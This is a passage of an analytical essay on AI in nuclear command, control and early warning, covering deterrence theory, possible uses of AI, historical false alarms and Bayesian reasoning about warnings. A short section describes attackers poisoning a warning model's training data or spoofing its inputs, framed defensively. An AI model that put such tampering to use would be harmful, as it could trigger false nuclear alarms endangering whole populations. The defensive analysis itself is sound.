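Doubt about survival may also affect how states use AI in their own nuclear forces. Horowitz proposes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept the risk of a faster but less reliable system, from which a confident state would gain little.

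Horowitz applies this to several countries. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who headed the command responsible for American nuclear bombers, said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop." Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz connects this with Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

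The Modern War Institute essay likewise interprets Russia's Poseidon torpedo partly as a sign of lingering fears about the credibility of its deterrent. It suggests that American missile defences might persuade other states that they need automated retaliation. The argument would then apply not only to states with weak arsenals, since leaders who expect the defences to keep improving may consider even a large force inadequate.

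Horowitz writes that military use of AI is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effects on nuclear stability, and he calls his predictions about vulnerable states an empirical question for the years ahead. His argument applies only when other things are equal, and he names several that may not be, including how likely leaders think accidents are and how fast the technology improves. Trust also changes with experience, so the same state might rely on a program too much at first and too little after an accident.

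Russia is an awkward case for the thesis. By most outside measures, its large and varied forces make its ability to retaliate among the most secure in the world. But the thesis concerns how confident Russian leaders are in that ability, which outsiders can't observe directly. It would be circular to infer low confidence from Russia's interest in risky weapons and then use it to explain that interest.

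Horowitz also suggests a rival explanation, that autocratic rulers may like automation because they distrust their soldiers and want fewer people involved in a launch. Russia and North Korea would fit this explanation even if they felt secure. China complicates both explanations. It has an authoritarian government and a smaller arsenal than Russia, yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons.

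A better test would be to study one state over time. For example, if the thesis is right, Britain would become more interested in risky uses of AI once it was convinced that a rival could follow its single patrolling submarine, even though its political system had not changed. Britain would not have to adopt them, because it could send a second submarine to sea instead.

Uncrewed weapons might also make a vulnerable state more secure. Horowitz notes that a state with few submarines or bombers could gain from uncrewed versions that stay at sea or in the air for months. These weapons would be more likely to survive an attack, but would have no one on board to control them. The net effect would depend on whether the hasty decisions prevented by greater confidence outnumbered the accidents caused by the uncrewed weapons.

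### When transparency is reassuring

Transparency, the degree to which others can see a state's forces and movements, threatens weapons that survive by hiding, but it can also reassure a rival that fears attack. Satellites that search for launchers can show them parked at their bases, which is some evidence that no attack is coming. Schelling argued that states could cooperate with potential enemies to guard against surprise attack as part of ordinary military policy, because doing so might improve their own military position.

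In the first-strike calculation, reassurance lowers q, the leader's estimate of the chance that a rival is preparing to attack. Suppose q starts at 10 percent. Surveillance would detect real preparations 90 percent of the time, but would also report false signs in 10 percent of crises when the rival is preparing nothing. If surveillance reports nothing, q falls to about 1 percent. If it reports signs of preparation, q rises to 50 percent, which is the threshold for striking first when tracking has halved L1.

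If AI reduced the rate of false signs from 10 percent to 1 percent, needless scares would become ten times rarer. But a leader who saw a sign would put q at about 91 percent, so the remaining mistakes would be more dangerous. Leaders would still do better to disperse their forces than to attack, because dispersal also denies a real attacker surprise and is easier to reverse if the sign was false.

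Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reviews several proposals for using AI to stabilise deterrence, including detecting threats more reliably, analysing an opponent's actions more accurately, simulating crises to learn an opponent's limits, and helping to verify arms control agreements. She doubts these benefits will appear soon because they depend on explainable algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which are rare among today's nuclear rivals.

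Her objection is strongest for joint systems. A state can watch a rival's bases with its own satellites without trusting the rival. It still has to interpret what it sees, which Zatsepina identifies as a harder problem. Russian ideas of deterrence emphasize coercion and early escalation more than Western ones do. Russia might move launchers to send a warning, and Western software built on different assumptions might classify the movement as preparation for an attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

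There is more practical experience with using AI for verification. According to Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. It combines data on ground vibrations, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring. These examples concern nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, not the hidden forces of existing nuclear powers.

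Allison and Herzog also expect AI to help states conceal nuclear programmes. Their model tracks the difference between the strength of concealment, which starts at 20 on an invented scale, and the strength of detection, which starts at 50. Concealment then improves along a curve driven by commercial AI, while detection advances in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. They chose these numbers to explore possibilities, so the model cannot show whether or when concealment will overtake detection.

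An arms control inspector needs to know how many mobile launchers exist, while an attacker needs to know where each one is now. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open at a base, where satellites could count them. The launchers could then leave and hide again. AI could make such counts cheaper and more frequent, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Counting submarines in port would likewise verify their number without revealing where they patrol.

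## Where AI enters warning and decision-making

In a crisis, a leader relies on reports from the warning system and the intelligence services to decide whether to wait, disperse forces or retaliate. AI could change those reports at many points between the sensor and the leader. The American system is the best documented. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) follows it through an imagined first strike and asks where AI might help or do harm.

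Published accounts seem to disagree about whether NC3 already contains AI. The Federation of American Scientists' report on an expert workshop, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says that parts of the American system contain AI, mainly in early warning and signal processing. A few months later Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote for the Arms Control Association that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. The workshop report counts as AI rule-based programs such as those that combine early-warning data from several command centres, while most of Shanahan's examples are newer machine-learning systems. According to the report, the United States is probably exploring machine learning for its nuclear forces, but it is unclear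 whether it is considering models that generate text.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Public evidence of American use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detect launches, remove false tracks, find faulty sensors | Rule-based programs in use, machine learning in development |
| Threat assessment | Combine sensor data with intelligence | Planned |
| Intelligence summaries | Search and condense reports | Trials in federal agencies, none confirmed inside NC3 |
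| Planning of options | Find targets, plan routes, draft options | Machine learning sorts satellite images for targeting, other uses proposed |
| Leaders' conferences | Retrieve information, compare options | Proposed |
| Transmission of orders | Reroute messages, check that they are genuine | Proposed |
| Maintenance | Predict failures, schedule repairs | Widely assumed, few details |
| Network defence | Detect and repair intrusions | Under way |

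### Sensing and threat assessment

By the 1970s, American warning satellites could detect a missile's heat automatically. Machine learning might do this more accurately. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the American company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for a longer conference with more people. But a program trained to discard false tracks may also discard a real missile that behaves unusually.

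Combining data can also hide whether satellites and radar have independently confirmed an attack. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about a rival's readiness and patrols to the sensor data. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the present semi-automated system, but gives no error rate for either. If such a program produced a single score, officers might not see that alarming intelligence had raised it even though radar had detected nothing. Showing each source separately would reduce this danger.

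Existing warning satellites have passed a formal certification process meant to ensure that they work exactly as intended, even under attack. The United States is now adding networks of smaller satellites, some of them commercial, faster than officials can decide how to certify them. Hays asks how much weight to give the new satellites' lower-quality data, and how anyone could certify a machine-learning program that combines it with other data.

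The most concrete plan for threat assessment is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request for proposals due by 24 September. The unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must handle a normal load of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute and bursts of up to five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Operators could not check such a burst by hand, so they would depend most on the software's confidence scores when the most data was arriving.

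In its request, the Pentagon asks for transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from, and direct links to automated command systems. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as help for missile defence crews, who must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Nuclear warning staff need to know about many of the same missiles, so they could also find the software useful. However, as Agahi points out, detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack.

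### Intelligence summaries and planning

A large language model could summarize reports that analysts have no time to read in a crisis, but it might invent facts or leave out caveats. Shanahan considers current models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions, though US federal agencies are testing them for other work. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop thought training, war games and intelligence work close to NC3 might be ready for language models, but said the risks were poorly understood.

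Planners prepare strike options in advance and can also create new ones during a crisis, which the US military calls adaptive planning. AI already contributes to the advance planning. According to Long, machine learning helps the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sort satellite images, which are the basis for much American nuclear and conventional targeting. He writes that this has not produced risky results so far and may prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The strike on the school in Minab is a reason to doubt that it would prevent them, because the US military had such software and its databases were still years out of date.

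Specialists disagree about how risky AI would be in later steps such as planning. Long considers planning one of the less risky uses, since the military already uses computer models for tasks such as planning bomber routes. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop put planning and targeting among the riskier uses, because the software would need a great deal of accurate data about enemy forces and might get theory or biased information instead. The risk probably depends on the task, since a planner can check a bomber route against known radar sites, but nobody can check in advance how a rival would respond to a limited nuclear strike.

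Software could also adjust an attack while it is under way. Long explains that if a missile failed at launch, a program could find another missile for the same target and identify which other target that would leave uncovered. This might allow a state to keep fewer weapons. He considers it very risky to let software redesign an attack, even with a president's authorisation. Hays sees a use for AI after an enemy strike, when commanders would need to know quickly which of their own forces and communication links had survived. He warns that such tools could lead to automated escalation unless their role is tightly limited.

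### Leaders' conferences

American officers hold a series of conferences as a warning develops. They assess the sensor data in the first, coordinate a response in the second if an attack seems likely, and oversee the launch orders in the last. A script keeps each conference short and ensures that someone records the decisions.

A president deciding under time pressure can consult a binder of reference material called the Black Book. Long imagines replacing it in stages. A tablet could first show the same pages, then add links to databases. Later versions might infer what the president wants to know from his or her searches, and finally recommend courses of action with their advantages and disadvantages. Although a president can already ask human advisers for all of this, each stage lets the software determine more of what the president sees, and Long thinks each stage probably adds risk.

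AI could also simulate how an adversary would react to each option. Hays thinks this could draw attention to options advisers had missed. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop considered predicting an adversary's behaviour a risky form of decision support.

Supporters mainly claim that AI would give leaders more time. If software shortened the assessment of a warning by three minutes, a leader who had ten minutes to decide would have 13, but only if nobody used the saving to act sooner. Workshop participants feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions. They added that leaders could gain time in other ways, including changes of doctrine, and knew of no agreed method for comparing these with AI. For example, a policy of waiting for the first explosions would remove the ten-minute deadline but leave the silos exposed. At the Federation of American Scientists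 roundtable in 2026, one panellist argued that delay can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats time to communicate.

### Orders, maintenance and network defence

If an attack damaged the communication network, AI could look for routes that still worked and send launch orders through them. Long compares this to packet switching, which engineers first developed for networks under attack and which now carries internet traffic. Hays warns that automatic rerouting might bypass an important decision-maker or cut off a command post. Authority would then pass to other people without anyone having chosen to transfer it.

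Software might also help crews check that an order is genuine, but an error could block a valid order or let a false one through. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent crews from arming them without the right code. Hays notes that designers meant these locks to slow the process and leave time for a final human check. Software built for speed could weaken that safeguard.

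Maintenance is the least disputed use. AI could predict which parts will fail and keep cryptographic keys and software up to date. Long thinks AI might also help prevent errors such as those of 2007, when the US Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons and components. A program could miss a fault or order an unnecessary repair, but in peacetime technicians usually have time to check.

In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that progress continued on using AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing programs that defend important military networks without waiting for a person. These programs could respond faster than human staff, but they might also mistake legitimate traffic for an intrusion and cut a link that commanders needed. An attacker could make such mistakes more likely by corrupting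 the data a program learns from.

### What American officials have said and funded

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then responsible for American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture, and asked for data scientists with AI expertise. He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Cotton's statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view that no state intends to integrate AI directly, unless Cotton meant only supporting uses. Hays sees the statement as a sign of growing momentum, but reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

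Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. They said much of the equipment was too old to run AI, which gives officials time to set rules before the new systems are ready. NC3 includes more than 200 separate acquisition programmes, so AI could enter through many small upgrades that each look harmless, without anyone assessing their combined effect.

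Published budgets reveal little about AI's role in nuclear warning and decision-making. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that Congress provided $593.8 million for Strategic Command's operations in fiscal year 2026, and cites an estimate of $946 billion for all American nuclear forces over ten years. Neither figure shows how much will go to AI.

Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Their judgement suggests that AI is unlikely to transform nuclear command soon, but it could still affect nuclear decisions through the intelligence analysis that informs them.

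### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

The evidence on other states is much weaker. Shanahan said nothing showed that any of them intended to integrate AI directly, but how much this proves depends on how much each state reveals. American commanders testify in public and the Pentagon advertises for software, so a large American programme would probably leave some trace, while North Korea could run a programme without outsiders noticing.

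The best evidence on China comes from its military purchasing. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, cites a study that found no projects to use AI in nuclear decisions among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the People's Liberation Army. However, secret projects would not appear in published requests, and warning software might not be classed as a nuclear decision project. The Chinese military is also building an information network that uses AI to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The commentary treats this as a conventional project, but China's leaders could rely on the same data in a nuclear crisis.

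Russia's best-known example is Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet launch system. It is evidence that Soviet leaders were willing to automate, but not that Russia uses machine learning in nuclear command today. Horowitz describes Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, but this concerns delivery rather than warning or advice. Britain and France have promised human control over nuclear weapons, but that promise does not specify what software their warning and planning staff use. Claims about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are based mostly on their incentives, such as the fear of losing a small arsenal.

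Not knowing how a rival uses AI can itself be dangerous. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop warned that states might make worst-case assumptions, for instance that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A state that believed this might expect a false alarm in the rival's system to trigger retaliation, even if people in the rival state still made every decision.

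### The indirect route through conventional intelligence

AI can influence a nuclear decision even if NC3 systems contain no AI. Suppose an AI program labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher. An analyst mentions the launcher in a report, a language model condenses that report with 50 others, and an officer uses the summary to brief the president. Shanahan warns that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of the situation.

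Parts of this route already exist. Machine learning sorts American satellite images, and GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Strategic Command relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to inform its leaders. The war with Iran showed how quickly the US military could bring AI into conventional intelligence work. No AI error is publicly known to have reached a nuclear briefing, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

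AI can also enter nuclear command through equipment shared with conventional forces. One group of American satellites is certified to carry nuclear orders but mostly carries conventional messages. The Pentagon is linking the sensors, weapons and command posts of all its services for conventional war, and Hays considers the tools for this directly relevant to NC3. The Federation of American Scientists proposes requiring new tests and authorisation before a support tool takes on a riskier function.

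Counting the same evidence twice is a particular danger. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing as if it is not. The leader should raise the estimate to about 31 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 64 percent. But if both reports came from the same misread image, the second would add nothing and the estimate should stay at 31 percent. Counting the image twice would wrongly raise it to 64 percent, above the 50 percent threshold in the earlier first-strike example, where better tracking halved the loss from striking first.

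False information can also reach leaders from outside the military. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and helped spread them. Shanahan adds that an adversary could fabricate recordings of political or military leaders during a crisis.

He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand for a record of data sources would help only if the record stayed attached as information passed from one report to the next. If a report passed through five offices and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping the record, the record would reach the leader intact about 59 percent of the time.

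### Human decisions based on machine-processed information

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to machines. Its main reason is that politicians trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Like warning software, such a system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. Nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance, so militaries gain less from AI there than in finding moving conventional targets.

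The argument that most leaders would keep the decision for themselves in most circumstances is convincing, but Perimetr is a partial counterexample. Long suggests that a ruler who distrusts subordinates and has no clear successor might see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation.

This argument is compatible with the indirect route because it concerns who makes the decision, not what that person believes when making it. A president who would never let a program order a launch might still act on a program's mistaken identification of missile launchers. The AI Frontiers commentary itself holds that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, partly by causing them to misjudge their opponents. It also says that leaders would not blindly follow machine advice that contradicted their own judgement, but this offers little protection if AI has already helped to form that judgement.

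How much AI adds to the danger is uncertain. Human analysts also misread photographs and leave out caveats, and Shanahan accepts that some effects may not differ much from those before AI. But one faulty program could put the same error into many reports at once. Shanahan calls for military exercises and for studies that trace where AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. An exercise could insert a false launcher sighting into routine intelligence and record whether anyone caught it before it reached the people playing the president's advisers.

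## False alarms in early warning

Infrared warning satellites compare the heat they detect with the heat of known missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. A system sensitive enough to catch every launch will also pick up many harmless events. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about odd readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America.

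Four incidents in that period went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. In one, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile. In another, a missile from a Soviet training launch seemed for a while to be heading towards the United States. Computer faults caused the other two. No incident reached the last stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

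### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning headquarters in Colorado. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to other command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident for President Carter is attached to a White House memo, Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*.

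Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that they were imaginary. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data straight from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that this data did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

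During the false alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, test software had crossed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the false alarm, it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

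Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) also describes missile and bomber crews on alert. These accounts could all be right if crews prepared at their posts without a formal order to raise the alert. Brown wrote his within weeks of the alarm, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

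Historians also disagree about the date of a telephone warning to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and came from a fault that put extra twos into the missile counts, which could explain the figure of 2,200.

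The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

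NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officer called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but he still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

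Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and set off the alarm again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines a second time.

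The chip may not be the whole explanation. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also blamed the software, which did not check outgoing messages properly. NORAD then changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and added a screen that showed its staff the messages they were sending.

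Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' errors. But a GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that either alarm could have had a worse outcome if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or if the two countries had been in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater also doubted whether staff busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

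### September 1983: Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow. Relations with the West were tense, and Soviet intelligence was running a programme called RYAN to look for signs of a surprise attack. The satellite system, which had only recently entered service, reported the launch of one American missile and then four more.

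Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a mass attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today, and ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. According to press reports recounted by Sweeney, an investigation found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a launch.

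Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly. A report from Petrov would have gone to more senior officers, who could also have noticed that the radars had detected no missiles. Much of the popular story depends on Petrov's memories, and nobody can know what the senior officers would have done.

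### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. At first its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

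The alarm ended when the crew saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some analysts treat this as the closest Russia came to a mistaken launch after the Cold War. Others doubt that Yeltsin ever faced a decision and suspect that he exaggerated the incident.

This radar correctly detected a real rocket, and a second sensor would have confirmed it. The crew lacked a message from their own government and had limited help from satellites. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect single launches, so a lack of any satellite detection would have been weak evidence against a lone missile.

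### What one alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. A hypothetical sensor might detect 99.9 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, ten million days would contain about 100 attacks and 1,000 false alarms. The sensor would detect nearly all the attacks, so about 100 of the 1,100 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

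In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. Ten million such days would contain 100,000 attacks and still only about 1,000 false alarms, so the probability that an alarm meant an attack would be about 99 percent. The sensor is equally good in both cases, and the results differ only because of the prior belief, which is the estimate of the chance of an attack made before the alarm.

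A leader's belief about how likely an attack is is a political judgement that nobody can check against a record of past nuclear attacks. A leader who wrongly thought an attack was likely would find a false alarm far more convincing than a calmer leader would.

A warning's content also affects how likely it is to be real. Suppose the chance of an attack on the night of Petrov's alarm was 1 in 1,000, and his satellites were as good as the imaginary sensor. The alarm alone would raise the probability to 91 percent. But if only one real attack in 100 would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few, the probability would fall to 17 percent. Petrov's reasoning was sound on those assumptions, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike on the leadership.

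### Confirmation by a second sensor

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor, while radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false alarm from a satellite, and a flock of birds or a piece of space debris may trigger one from a radar, but a single cause is unlikely to trigger both at once. Hart and Goldwater called this double check a fundamental feature of the American system.

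If a second, equally good sensor is added to the imaginary one and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. If both then give an alarm in peacetime, the probability of an attack is about 99.9 percent. But if the second sensor gives a false alarm one time in ten when the first one does, a double false alarm occurs once in 100,000 days, and the probability of an attack is only about 50 percent.

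| Chance of attack that day | One alarm | Two alarms, independent errors | Two alarms, second errs one time in ten when the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | over 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

A second sensor that detects nothing can be just as informative. In the severe crisis, the probability of an attack after one alarm is 99 percent, but it drops to about 9 percent if the second sensor is working and detects nothing. Forden and colleagues think the most important thing warning satellites have done so far is assure leaders that nobody has launched.

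An AI model that reads both feeds could weaken this check. During training, it would learn that a radar track usually follows the heat from a launch. After a false flash on the satellite feed, it might then interpret faint radar noise as a missile. An error in its training simulations, a software fault or an intruder could also affect how it reads both kinds of data. Officers might then see "satellite: confirmed" and "radar: confirmed" on the screen and count the same piece of evidence twice.

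Combining the feeds is acceptable if officers can still see each one separately. In 1979 and 1980, the faults were in computers and communication lines downstream of the sensors, and officers discovered them because satellite data also reached the command posts directly. A state could keep those direct feeds or use a separate model for each sensor, though separate models may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same simulations.

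### Why a learned detector is hard to test

Developers have plenty of real data on single launches. Warning satellites have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches, and reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. But developers have no real data on a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming, and nuclear explosions that disturb the radars. Horowitz warns that training a system on simulated attacks increases the risk of a hidden flaw in the algorithm.

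A simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of. The Soviet satellites were new in September 1983, and the false alarm came around the autumn equinox, when the sun was at an unusual angle. A learned filter could have recognised the reflected sunlight if its training data had included examples, but engineers who had not foreseen such reflections would probably have left them out of a simulation.

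The rates in the example would also be hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that a detector raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 days, its owners would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings could shorten this, but only for the conditions they contain. To show with the same confidence that the detector misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss. A computer can simulate that many attacks quickly, but success would show only that the detector works on simulated attacks.

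A filter trained to recognise past missiles by their speed, shape and altitude might discard the unfamiliar track of a new weapon, such as a hypersonic glide vehicle, as an error. Each time a rival changed a missile or its decoys, the filter's developers would have to revise their simulations using incomplete intelligence.

False alarms can also be caused deliberately by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or its software false signals that look genuine. Horowitz notes that either a rival or a third party could do this. A third party might want to start a war between two other states, while a rival might prefer to cause so many false alarms that staff stop believing them. Physically faking a launch would be difficult because it would have to fool infrared satellites and radars in different places. Changing the data inside a computer that serves both could be easier.

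The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes how an attacker could corrupt a model's training data to give it a hidden weakness, or give the finished model inputs designed to mislead it. The memo recommends simulated attacks on the software and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

Even without actual interference, the fear of it makes a silent radar less reassuring. In the severe crisis, a silent radar reduced the probability of attack from 99 to 9 percent. If officers think an attacker would blind that radar one time in ten, its silence reduces the probability only to 91 percent.

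### Could AI expose false alarms and gain time?

Better filtering would help even if it were far from perfect. If software cut the imaginary sensor's false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, the probability that a peacetime alarm signaled a real attack would rise from 9 percent to 50 percent, and false alarms would occur every 274 years instead of every 27. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that detects faulty equipment could prevent some of them.

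The four alarms moderately support this argument. In 1979 and 1980, a program comparing the displays with the sensor data could have exposed the errors almost at once without machine learning, and the changes NORAD made afterwards were ordinary checks and procedures. In 1983, a learned filter could have helped only if it had been trained on similar reflections. In 1995, software could have matched the radar track with Norway's announcement if someone had entered the announcement into the system.

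AI could also give decision-makers more time. In November 1979, officers noticed contradictions within a minute, but the conference took almost six minutes to reach a conclusion. A program that listed the contradictions at once might have saved three or four of those minutes, which would be a lot if missiles from a nearby submarine could land in 15 minutes. During a real attack, a program that could recognise a faint or partly hidden launch might raise the alarm sooner.

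But radar still can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, however quickly a program interprets the satellite data. Leaders who acted on the faster satellite report alone would not have the radar reading, which made the difference between 99 and 9 percent in the crisis example. The minutes AI saves are most valuable if leaders use them to wait for the radar. Whether they would wait depends partly on how much they trust the first report, which researchers have studied in experiments.

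## Why people over-trust or under-trust machine advice

An officer watching a warning display can trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when it would have been right to follow it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Nobody can tell from a single decision which of these is at work, because whether it is sensible to follow the software depends on how reliable the software is.

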